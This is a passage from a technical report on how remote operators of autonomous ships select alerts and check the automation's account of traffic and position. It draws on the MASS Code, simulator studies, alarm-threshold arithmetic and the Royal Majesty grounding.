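Other alarms left too little time to react. The researchers concluded that alarm limits designed for a ship's bridge may not suit a control room. An officer on board has been following events and can act on a late alarm, but someone ashore must first find out what is going on. The flags also did not show how fast a value was changing. Some participants sensed that a situation was heading for a red flag, but others felt no urgency until events overtook them. The researchers recommended earlier alarms that show the trend.

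The operators also had to judge when to involve someone else. When an engine failed, the operator soon asked for the engineer because he knew he lacked the expertise. In the collision scenario, the operator believed he could manage and later admitted that he had called the captain late. No rule specified when he had to call. The captain then needed more time to build a picture of the situation from conversation and shared screens.

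Each scenario had a single operator, the prototype had technical faults, and the researchers tested no alternative design. Their paper gives no response times or error rates. The trials are good evidence of how selection can fail in a control room, but they can't show how often it would fail with a finished system and trained staff.

### Showing only the critical readings

One response to an overcrowded overview is to show less. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tested this on engine-room monitoring with 16 marine engineers. Half were senior, and the group averaged about four years at sea. Each engineer used two displays of a simulated engine room, both of which grouped readings by what they revealed, such as whether the cylinder cooling was adequate. The full display showed every reading at once. The reduced display showed only the readings that had scored highest for importance in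 earlier research, and a click opened a box with the rest.

The engineers worked through four scenarios of nine and a half minutes each. Every scenario had two faults, such as a worn cooling pump or a blocked air filter, and each fault lasted two minutes. The important readings alone were enough to reveal every fault. Three times per scenario, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screen and asked the engineers about the engine's readings and condition. They also measured how quickly the engineers named an abnormal reading.

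In the first two scenarios, which proved easier, the displays did not differ significantly in awareness, detection or speed. In the harder pair the full display did better:

| Measure in the harder scenarios | Better display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the engine's condition | Full | 0.013 |
| Demand on attention, as the engineers rated it | Full (lower demand) | 0.014 |
| Time to notice the worn pump | Full | 0.042 |
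| Time to notice the blocked filter | Full | 0.003 |
| Detection of the worn pump | Full | 0.046 |
| Detection of the blocked filter | Full | 0.020 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the displays were in fact equally good.)

The researchers had expected engineers to click only when the main readings left them in doubt. Instead, most clicked continuously, which kept their attention near the cursor and added a second task to the monitoring. All the engineers looked at the signs of each fault at least once while it lasted, but looking did not ensure that they noticed the change. In the easier scenarios, the reduced display seems to have helped them remember individual values more accurately, but they also more often gave the old value after it had changed.

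The researchers treat the results from the easier scenarios as partial support for showing fewer readings, but with 16 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two displays work equally well. The evidence against the reduced display is also limited. Several of the many comparisons have p-values close to 0.05, and the harder scenarios used different faults from the easier ones, so workload may not be the only explanation. Each engineer also watched only one engine, with no traffic.

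The study does show that opening details takes attention away from the rest of the display, which is why the fourth step of the procedure calls for a definite question. For several ships, the researchers advise giving each set of information enough time but not too much, so that operators don't carry one ship's values over to the next. (Displays that explain the machine's reasoning come up in the section on designing displays.)

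### Alerts under the MASS Code

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code follows the basic principles of the 2010 bridge standard, which sorts alerts into four priorities:

| Priority | Condition | Signal on a conventional bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery | Follows a separate IMO code |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action to avoid a hazardous situation | Flashes and sounds until someone acknowledges it or the condition ends |
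| Warning | Needs immediate attention as a precaution | Flashes, with a brief sound |
| Caution | Needs more than ordinary attention | Steady light, no acknowledgement |

If someone silences an alarm without acknowledging it, the sound normally restarts after 30 seconds. An unacknowledged warning should repeat or become an alarm within five minutes.

For autonomous ships, IMO wants alerts to help people notice a situation, evaluate it and judge which of several alerts is most urgent, and to support effective supervision. Several of the chapter's ten principles bear directly on selection:

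- One situation should produce only one alert, if practicable, and the system should be able to keep the number of alerts low, especially at high priority (II/13.3.2 and 13.3.5).
- Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do (II/13.3.3).
- The sound should guide the operator to the station responsible for the function. The operator should acknowledge a dangerous-target alarm at the station that provides collision avoidance, where the related information is available (II/13.3.6).
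- Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert. Other stations may display it, and relevant stations should show what the operator has done about it (II/13.3.7 and 13.3.8).

The chapter adds alerts that a conventional ship wouldn't need. Two cover fallback states: one for when the ship is entering a fallback state or needs to, and one for when it has left its operating limits and can't reach one. Others cover equipment failures that remove a backup, and critical systems that are about to exceed the conditions they were designed for. The centre's own power, communications, software and workstations also need alerts, because people could mistake a frozen screen for a sign that nothing is happening on the ship.

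A workstation that receives alerts from several ships should be able to organise them by ship and delegate the alerts of selected ships to another workstation (II/13.4.2). If one of six ships is in difficulty, its operator can keep that ship's alerts and pass those of the other five to a colleague, who then acknowledges them. The chapter does not specify whether control of those five ships moves with their alerts. The centre's procedures should specify this. Otherwise, one person may be responding to a ship's alerts while another controls it.

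The chapter also does not say how to rank alerts from different ships. The 2010 standard lists alerts by priority and then in order of occurrence, which works for a single bridge. If a centre groups its list by ship, an alarm from the sixth ship can end up below a caution from the first. Sorting the whole fleet's alerts by priority avoids this, but two collision alarms still have the same priority even if one leaves three minutes to act and the other fifteen. The operator or the software has to compare the time left.

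### How many alerts are real

Chapter 13 sets no limit on false alerts or missed events, so someone has to choose the thresholds. Suppose a group of ships has 1,000 encounters with other vessels, and 5 of those encounters need human help. The system flags 95% of those 5 and 2% of the other 995.

Real alerts = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alerts = 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

Share of alerts that are real = 4.75 / (4.75 + 19.9) ≈ 0.19

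Only about one alert in five is real, although the system handles 98% of ordinary encounters correctly. Ordinary encounters outnumber those that need help by 199 to 1, so the 2% the system gets wrong produce most of the alerts. On a quieter route where only 1 encounter in 1,000 needs help, about one alert in 22 from the same system would be real.

The system also misses an average of 0.25 encounters out of the five, or one in every 4,000 encounters overall. When it misses one, the operator's screen looks the same as when all is well.

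If the system scores each encounter for risk and sends an alert when the score exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more dangerous encounters. The detection rates below are assumptions, and the last four columns apply to 1,000 encounters.

| Threshold | Flags among encounters that need help | Flags among the rest | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Silent misses |
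|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 45% | 1.0 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% | 0.25 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 4.95 | 99.5 | 5% | 0.05 |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one costs about 20 false alerts for each additional encounter caught. From middle to low, the price is about 400. (With alerts based on the closest point of approach, the numbers run the other way: a larger distance limit makes the system more sensitive and so corresponds to a lower threshold.)

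The low threshold is the safest only if operators keep responding to its alerts. If they overlook more than about 4% of the real ones, it catches fewer encounters than the middle threshold would with a fully attentive operator. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* sorts operators' responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and links poorly calibrated trust to more misses and false alarms. An encounter can go unnoticed because the system sent no alert or because the operator dismissed it.

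Conventional ships show what happens when crews get too many alerts. For *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships, examined more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 ships and found that most alarms had little operational value. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* adds that fewer than half of the ships met the recommended benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour, and that the worst peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits. Marine Link reports that in an earlier Lloyd's Register study, bridge alarms peaked at 74 an hour in a situation that required officers to concentrate closely.

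If six ships each sent 30 alarms an hour to the same operator, one would arrive every 20 seconds. That is a reason to raise alarm thresholds, but the MUNIN trials support earlier alarms, which usually require lower thresholds. False alerts are easier to notice than missed ones because operators experience them every day and the alert log records them. When the system fails to raise an alarm, the log has no entry, so a centre that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will tend to set them too high.

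A centre can partly resolve the conflict with two thresholds. The system shows a silent caution with the trend at the lower threshold and sounds an alarm at the higher one. The caution provides early information without interrupting the operator, but the operator must scan the overview often enough to see it.

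## Checking whether the machine's account is right

After opening an item, the operator must find out whether the machine's account of it is correct. For a single vessel, the display may show position, course, speed, name, type and closest point of approach. The operator rarely has time to check all of these, but usually only one or two affect what to do next.

### A checking procedure

1. Name the claim that matters, in a form that could turn out to be false. "That vessel will pass half a mile ahead of us" is specific enough to test, while "the traffic picture looks fine" isn't.
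2. Work out how the claim could be wrong, and find a source that does not share that error. If a vessel's course comes from its own AIS broadcast, for example, radar can check it, because radar measures the vessel directly.
3. Decide what the second source should show if the claim is true, then look and compare. People who look first often find a way to fit what they see to what they already believe.
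4. Accept the claim if the sources agree. If they disagree and it is clear which one is wrong, correct the account, for example by switching to another position source. Otherwise, treat the object as uncertain and act cautiously.

Under Rule 7 of COLREG, a vessel must assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information. An operator who can't resolve a disagreement therefore has to plan for the more dangerous possibility. That may mean passing at a greater distance, slowing down to gain time or calling the master.

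A check also needs a deadline, which is the last moment when the ship can still get clear. If the second source can't provide a result by then, the operator should act without it.

### When two displays are one source

A supervisor cannot check the ship's position by comparing the electronic chart with a second screen if both take the position from the same satellite receiver. An error in the receiver shifts the ship's position on both screens by the same distance in the same direction, so both could show the ship in the middle of the channel when it is not.

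Suppose each display shows a wrong position for one hour in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both displays would be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours, and even then they would probably disagree. If the shared receiver causes all the errors, both displays are wrong together for one hour in 1,000, and comparing them never reveals the fault.

The second source therefore has to be independent of the error the operator suspects. Radar and a camera detect a boat independently, but software may use the same heading sensor to place both their detections on the map. A heading error then rotates both sets of detections by the same angle.

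Comparing radar echoes with AIS positions for several vessels at once can help to locate such a fault:

- If one vessel's AIS symbol lies away from its echo and the others match, the fault probably lies in that vessel's broadcast or in the matching of the two.
- If all the symbols are off by the same distance in the same direction, the ship's own position is probably wrong.
- If the gap grows with distance, the heading is the likelier cause. An error of 1° displaces an echo by about 130 metres at 4 nautical miles, but only about 30 metres at 1 mile.

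Operators can check the machine's account only if they know which sensors feed which display. The company should give them a diagram of these connections and update it whenever the equipment changes.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island on the way from Bermuda to Boston. None of the 1,509 people on board died. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where her officers thought she was. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed without allowing for wind and current. Over the next day and a half, wind and current pushed the ship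 sideways at an average of about half a knot.

The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. The screen measured about 8 by 9 centimetres and was in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marking. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on track.

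The crew had several checks, but none of them was independent of the error:

- The autopilot had an alarm that compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed.
- The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master had instructed, but took the coordinates from the satellite receiver.
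- The master compared the plotted positions with the map on the radar screen, which used the same receiver.
- The chief officer looked for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and found a radar target at the expected time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The lights of the two buoys flash in different patterns, but glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming the buoy by eye.

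The last check did use a separate sensor. It failed because the chief officer relied on the wrong position to identify the target, and a radar echo does not show which buoy it came from.

Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system that used transmitters on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C position with the satellite position at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the difference at 17:00 would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

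The depth sounder could also have warned them, but its alarm was still set to zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres of water under the keel. At 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. He had not seen the next buoy, but told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

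The NTSB thought the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The probable cause it gave included their overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the shipping company, called for bridge procedures that use landmarks, depth soundings, navigational aids and more than one source of position.

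A remote operator today would in some respects have fewer independent sources than the crew had, although the accident is three decades old and the autopilot's manufacturer changed its software afterwards. The United States shut down Loran-C in 2010, and an uncrewed ship has no lookout to report white water. The remaining sources are radar distances to charted land, the depth sounder and the cameras, provided that the operator can open them.

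### Signs and checks for the main errors

Most sensing errors leave some trace, though a missed object may leave none.

| Error | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Often none; sometimes a light on camera or an echo without a track, or other vessels steering around an empty patch | Radar with little filtering; thermal camera |
| False object | Appears on one sensor only, flickers, or keeps the same position relative to one's own ship | A different type of sensor that would detect a real object there |
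| Wrong classification | Label keeps changing, or does not fit the vessel's speed, lights or behaviour | A person looks at the camera image, including lights and signals |
| Two tracks swapped | After two vessels pass close together, each name continues on the other's course | Match each name to a vessel by camera and a fresh AIS report |
| Delayed data | Old time stamp; picture freezes or jumps | Compare the ship's time stamp with the centre's clock; turn a camera and time the response |
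| Wrong own position | Radar coastline does not fit the chart; all AIS symbols are off in the same direction | Radar distances to charted objects; water depth |
| Degraded sensor | Familiar objects appear later or fainter than usual | Test the sensor on a charted buoy; compare another type of sensor |

The scheduled looks at lightly filtered data are the time to check for missed objects, by questioning whether water that the system reports as empty really is. Another vessel that turns for no visible reason is also worth a look, because its crew may see something that the ship's sensors have missed.

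With a suspected false object, a second sensor that shows nothing is good evidence only if it would have shown a real object. Let *p* be the chance that the object is real before the check, and *d* the chance that the camera would show it if it were. If the camera never shows an object that isn't there, then after a blank image:

Chance that the object is real = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

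If the starting chance is even (*p* = 0.5), a blank image on a clear night (*d* = 0.9) reduces it to about 9%. In fog (*d* = 0.2), a blank image reduces it only to 44%, so the operator has learned very little. Even 9% may be too high to ignore if the object could be a small boat with people in it. The absence of an AIS signal is weak evidence in either case, since many small craft don't transmit.

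A person usually has to look at the object to catch a wrong classification. The software may display a confidence score, but the score comes from the same classifier and may reflect the same mistake. AIS can supply the type of ship, but someone on board entered it by hand, so it may also be wrong.

When two tracks are swapped, an operator who radios a vessel by the name on the display may reach the other vessel and agree a manoeuvre with the wrong crew. The operator can reduce this risk by stating the position of the vessel being called and asking it to confirm its position and course.

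Sensors can also degrade without failing. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, list several causes that matter near land. Port structures block satellite signals or reflect them towards the antenna. Inertial sensors can bridge gaps in the satellite signal by measuring the ship's own motion, but they drift during slow docking manoeuvres. One cause can degrade several sensors at once, so a camera and a lidar that both show clear water in heavy spray do not independently confirm that the water is clear.

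### A worked example

Own ship steers north at 12 knots. Another vessel is 4 nautical miles away, bearing 045° (north-east). The traffic picture shows it steering 270° (west) at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the formulas for the closest point of approach give:

**r** = (2.83, 2.83) nautical miles

**v** = (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots

TCPA = 67.9 / 288 = 0.236 hours ≈ 14 minutes

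CPA = 0

The two ships are on a collision course. Now suppose that the other vessel's true course is 280°:

**v** = (−11.82, 2.08) − (0, 12) = (−11.82, −9.92) knots

TCPA = 61.5 / 238 = 0.258 hours ≈ 15.5 minutes

CPA ≈ 0.35 nautical miles, or about 650 metres

The ships collide if the other vessel steers 270°, but at 280° it crosses ahead and passes 650 metres away. Each degree changes the closest distance by about 65 metres. Displaying 280° when the vessel is really steering 270° is more dangerous than the reverse error, because the operator sees a gap of 650 metres where there is none.

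The claim to check is the course. If it comes from AIS, the operator can take repeated bearings by radar or camera. At 270° the bearing would stay the same, and at 280° it would slowly decrease:

| Minutes from now | Bearing if the course is 270° | Bearing if the course is 280° | Distance (270° / 280°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 045° | 045° | 4.0 / 4.0 miles |
| 3 | 045° | 044° | 3.2 / 3.2 miles |
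| 6 | 045° | 042° | 2.3 / 2.5 miles |
| 9 | 045° | 038° | 1.5 / 1.7 miles |

If the bearings are accurate to about 1°, three minutes are not enough to tell the two courses apart, but six probably are. By then the ships are less than 2.5 miles apart. If own ship needs six minutes to get clear, as in the earlier ferry example, the operator would have about two minutes left after the check.

Waiting for a check makes sense only when the result would change the action, so the operator may not need to wait here. The other vessel is on the starboard side, so under COLREG own ship has to keep out of its way. An immediate turn to starboard, to 040°, gives a closest distance of about 1.4 miles if the other vessel is steering 270° and 1.7 miles if it is steering 280°. After six minutes of checking, the same turn gives only 0.8 or 1.2 miles respectively. These figures ignore the time the turn takes.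 The early turn is safe whichever course is right, so it is better to turn first and continue checking afterwards.

A delay in the data has a smaller effect here. At 12 knots a vessel covers about 62 metres in 10 seconds, so a position that is 10 seconds old is out by that distance. If the software compares it with own ship's current position, the calculated closest distance is off by about 44 metres. That error hardly matters at 4 miles, but it matters beside a quay. Delay also matters more if the other vessel has just turned.

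### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose research the NTSB cited, distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, people follow the machine despite evidence against it, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did when the lookouts reported lights and shallow water. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

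The ship's history shows how the second kind develops. The satellite position had often become erratic before, and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded when it did. The crew learned to treat the alarm as their main sign of trouble, although it was only a backup to the indicators on the receiver. On this voyage the alarm did not sound, and they had no reason to suspect the position. An operator ashore who has received a hundred correct alerts could easily take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

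A simulator exercise with 60 navigation students shows how long a gradual error can go unnoticed. In *Future of Maritime Autonomy* (2022), Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam divided the students into groups of five or six for a ten-minute watch near Land's End in England, and shifted the ship's satellite position by another 300 metres every two minutes. The radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart, but the students took 8 minutes on average to spot the error, which had by then grown to 1.2 kilometres.

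Even those who noticed the shift within three minutes struggled to work out its direction. Several groups did not think to check the position with the radar or gyro compass. In a questionnaire before the exercise, 82.5% had said that they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, so saying this did not ensure that they checked them.

An average of 8 minutes is close to the longest time the exercise allowed, and few groups took part. Palbar Misas and colleagues expect experienced mariners to react sooner, but did not test any. But detection should have been easier for the students than it would be for a lone operator with six ships, because the students had answered questions about cyberattacks beforehand and had several people on one bridge.

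Noticing that something is wrong and finding the cause are separate skills. In his doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan (2024) examined both in two bridge-simulator studies, a pilot with 50 participants and a final study with 60. Seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing faults in the automation, and their performance varied with their background. Chan concludes that, with their current education, seafarers lack situational awareness when they use highly sophisticated navigation systems, and he recommends changes to officer training.

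The operator recognises a fault through the comparison in the third step of the checking procedure. In the fourth step, diagnosis determines whether the operator corrects the account or treats it as uncertain. An operator who can't diagnose a fault can still act cautiously, but has no reason to without first recognising it. Both of Chan's studies concern officers on a ship's bridge, so they don't show how well remote operators would do with only the data on their screens.

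### What automation and workload do to awareness

People can check the machine's account only if they have their own picture of the situation to compare it with. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023), Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested how automation and workload affect that picture. Sixteen university students each sailed a simulated 75-metre coastal cargo ship in a Danish fjord, following one route by hand and another on autopilot. Half had a light secondary workload, mostly simple sound signals, and the other half had more signals with harder tasks, such as remembering a four-digit number.

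The researchers stopped the simulation three times on each route, hid the screen and asked the students about the three levels of situational awareness. The perception questions were about the number and type of vessels close by, the comprehension questions were about the ship's position and the water under the keel, and the projection questions were about the distance to the next turning point and the change of course there.

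| Measure | Autopilot compared with manual steering | High compared with low workload |
|---|---|---|
| Overall awareness | Lower (p = 0.0008) | Lower (p = 0.019) |
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | No significant difference | Lower (p = 0.044) |
| Projection | Lower (p = 0.0001) | Lower (p = 0.048) |

The two effects added up, so awareness was worst with the autopilot on and a high workload. The researchers found no sign that the autopilot made up for the extra tasks by freeing attention. Overall perception did not differ significantly, but students using the autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were close, even though the display marked these in bright red. They were better at describing buildings on the shore, which suggests that they were looking around but paying less attention to what mattered for navigation.

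The strong result for projection may partly reflect who needed the information, because someone who steers by hand has to know where the next turn is and how far to turn, while someone using the autopilot does not. The questions also did not ask where other vessels would go. Müller-Plath and colleagues point out that the students could prepare for the repeated questions, so awareness in real operation might be worse. None of the participants was a mariner. The researchers had seen no systematic difference between students and professionals in earlier work, but they want to repeat the test with experts and a larger sample.

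The experiment contained no false information, so it doesn't measure how well people catch errors. It does support two precautions. Operators should have few other duties while they are checking, and before they look at the software's prediction, they should estimate where the traffic will be in a few minutes. Training against over-trust can also help, but even a well-trained operator can't check the account without an independent source.

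### Checks that the software makes itself

Software can compare sensors faster than a person can, and it isn't subject to lapses in concentration. Kondratyev and colleagues tested such a system over five days, in 40 runs that covered channel transit, approach to a berth, docking and mooring. In 16 of the runs they degraded one or more sensors. The system identified all 64 records in which a fault was active, and took about 3 seconds on average to detect a fault. When it could no longer rely on its sensors, it shifted authority from the automation towards the operator.

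The study separates accuracy, the size of the position error, from integrity, the ability to warn users in time not to rely on the position. The system calculates a limit within which the true error should lie and compares it with the largest acceptable error, which was 2 metres in the channel. In runs with a single fault, the error stayed within the calculated limit 99.3% of the time. The *Royal Majesty* had lost both accuracy and integrity, but a clear warning would have made her officers far safer even with a poor position.

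The 3-second detection time is not directly comparable with the students' 8 minutes, because the faults and tasks were different. The researchers chose the faults, so the trial can't show how the system would handle a fault its designers had not foreseen. All the runs with faults took place in bad weather and those without faults in calm or moderate conditions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the faults on accuracy from that of the weather. The researchers did not examine the operators' workload or trust.

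The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was an automatic check too, and it failed because both sides of the comparison used the same inputs. Before relying on such a check, operators need to know what it compares, which inputs the two sides share and which faults it covers.

### What the MASS Code asks for

Paragraph II/10.7 of the MASS Code sets out what the software should allow onboard crew and remote operators to do. IMO lists four means of oversight and control:

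- Operators should receive accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, so that they can interpret the context.
- They should be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time during operations, both the accuracy of its output and the effectiveness of its performance. The software should support this with timely indicators of task status.
- They should be able to take over, adjust or override the system quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption.
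- They should be able to give timely input and direction, and get understandable feedback and confirmation where necessary.

The second point bears on checking, but its wording leaves a gap. A status indicator can confirm that the collision-avoidance software is running and has finished its latest calculation, but not that the vessel on the display is really steering 270°, because the indicator comes from the system whose output is in question. An administration that accepted status indicators alone would satisfy part of the sentence and leave the operator unable to verify accuracy.

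Other parts of the Code address particular errors. Remote operators should know the status of the connection to the ship (III/18.2.4), and a person or system should monitor the connection's performance against stated requirements (III/17.2.9). These provisions make delayed data easier to recognise, although IMO sets no maximum delay. An independent function or a person able to detect failures should continuously supervise the stability control system (III/19.2.2). The chapter on navigation has no similar provision for independently checking the traffic picture.

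The designer and the administration have to fill that gap for each ship. For every claim an operator will act on, they can ask which other source would reveal an error and whether the operator can open that source at the workstation. They should also ask whether the source remains available when the data link is weak, since the ship may give raw radar and camera images low priority.

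## Designing displays that support selection and checking

An operator can compare two sources only if the workstation gives access to both, and can question a planned turn only if the screen shows it before the ship turns. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how far a display shows what the automation perceives, decides and plans, and why. A more transparent display lets the operator check more, but it also increases the amount they have to read.

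### How researchers worked out what to show

Much of the work on ship displays comes from Koen van de Merwe of the classification society DNV. For his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators and studied the collision regulations to find out what information people need to supervise collision avoidance. The list was too long for one screen and would overload the supervisor if shown in full, but cutting it to a few items would hide the system's reasoning.

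In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sort the information by the functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, then present it in reverse order. They explain that a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. The first layer shows the decision and the planned actions, the second adds the analysis behind the decision, and the third adds the input data. Carrying out the action has no separate layer because it involves no further processing of information.

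To test the layers, a navy-certified navigator built 70 traffic situations in a simulator, varying the type of encounter, traffic density, presence of land and room to manoeuvre. Two independent navigators reviewed the situations over a day and a half. In a second workshop, two navigators looked at five situations with the layers switched on and described aloud how they thought the system would resolve each one.

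The set has no bad weather, technical failures or risk of grounding, and own ship is never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. It is therefore suited to testing whether people understand a working system, but not whether they would notice a faulty one.

### One crossing encounter, layer by layer

In the previous section's worked example, own ship is heading north and would collide in about 14 minutes with a vessel heading west from the north-east. The software plans the early turn to starboard, to 040°. The display elements that van de Merwe and colleagues designed would show the operator the following.

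| Layer | On the screen | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and plan | The letters "GW" for give way; the planned track in three steps of six minutes; current and next course and speed | What will the ship do? |
| Analysis | The other vessel in red, because its predicted closest distance is below the minimum, with codes for a crossing and a motor vessel; in orange, any other vessel that matters for the turn; a marking around own ship of where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind the choice of safe speed | Why this manoeuvre? |
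| Input data | A marker and a provisional type for every detected vessel; the status of the sensors | What is the analysis based on? |

The first layer is enough for the operator to catch a plainly wrong plan, such as a turn to port across the other vessel's bow. The second also lets the operator notice when the software has labelled a fishing vessel as an ordinary motor vessel or left a nearby boat out of its reasoning. The third can reveal that a sensor has failed.

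Sensor status doesn't show the operator how much an error would matter. A display can show this by converting the uncertainty into a quantity the operator acts on, such as the closest distance between the ships. Suppose the other vessel's course could be off by 5° in either direction. If the autonomous ship stays on its present course, the other vessel might pass about 320 metres ahead or astern. After the turn, the closest distance would be between 1.2 and 1.5 miles. An operator who sees both ranges knows that the turn is sound despite the uncertainty. "Course 270° ± 5°" contains the same information, but the operator would have to calculate the distances.

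All the layers also rely on the same tracks. Suppose the other vessel's AIS broadcast gives its course as 280° when it is really steering 270°, and the software acts only on predicted distances below a quarter of a mile. The first layer then shows own ship holding its course, the second gives a closest distance of 650 metres, and the third lists AIS as working. The layers are consistent, but the ships are on a collision course. The operator can detect the error only if the display shows the source of the course and lets them check it against radar bearings.

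### The experiment with 34 navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They viewed 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

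More transparency improved situational awareness without increasing mental workload, but the navigators took longer to comprehend the decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at every level of transparency, except that it no longer impaired the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning when transparency was higher. The researchers therefore recommend transparency but advise care in time-critical applications.

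The delay matters more when less time is left. An operator with eight minutes left has time to read the reasons, but one with a minute may not. This supports always showing the plan and opening the reasons on request. The experiment measured awareness, workload and comprehension time, so it shows how well people understood the system but not how often they would have caught a mistake.

The result on workload may not hold everywhere. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, an earlier review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, includes one study in which people looked at the display for longer as it showed more information, and another in which extra text appeared to increase workload. Other studies in the review found no change in workload or a reduction.

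USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported in 2026 that transparent displays increased workload in its experiment (p = 0.002) and that participants with opaque displays scored higher on comprehension and projection (p = 0.005). Both effects were large. The experiment did not involve ship navigation, but the result is relevant to an operator with several ships because participants had to perform several tasks at once.

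In a presentation, van de Merwe (2023) listed three limits to transparency, which he took from Endsley. Useful information can get lost among other information, the display may fail to integrate it, and the information has little effect if the person has no means of control. For example, a better explanation does not help an operator whose override comes too late.

### A confidence figure beside the advice

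A single number takes less time to read than a layer of reasons. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) tested whether showing the system's confidence as a number would help people decide when to follow its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives a fuller account.

Fifty-six psychology students took part online on their own computers. Each saw 40 simplified encounters between two ships, 32 of which required a turn. An imperfect aid recommended a direction, and the student chose a wide or narrow turn to the left or right. Half of the students also saw a confidence figure with the recommendation. The researchers made the aid err more often when the two directions were harder to tell apart, and lowered the figure accordingly.

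| Difficulty | Encounters | Displayed confidence | Correct advice | Advice followed (average of both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The figure made no significant difference to how often students followed advice on turns. Those who saw it followed 75% of the advice, and the others followed 72%. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as probable if the figure had no effect on compliance as if it had one. The ships passed at similar distances in both groups. When the advice was wrong, students with the figure followed it 61% of the time and the others 51%. That difference was not significant either, but it gives no sign that the figure protected students from following wrong advice.

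The design of the figure may explain part of this. It varied by only 15 percentage points, while the proportion of correct advice varied by 41. Students could not know that advice marked 76% was always right, or that advice marked 68% was right only slightly more than half the time. They also complied less as difficulty increased, so they may have inferred much of what the figure was supposed to add from the encounter itself or from the aid's earlier mistakes. The experiment is good evidence against this figure, but weaker evidence against a well-calibrated one.

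Another experiment in the 2025 paper, with 72 students, tested an explanation given in advance. The researchers told the students that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision regulations. The students then followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, although turning left went against the simple rule they had learned.

Pharmer and colleagues compare this with their earlier study and see an improvement. But the earlier aid did not take the regulations into account, so the advice had changed along with the explanation. They also cite two figures for compliance with left turns in the earlier study, 48% and 63%, and the new result is an improvement only over the lower one.

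### A suggested route without reasons

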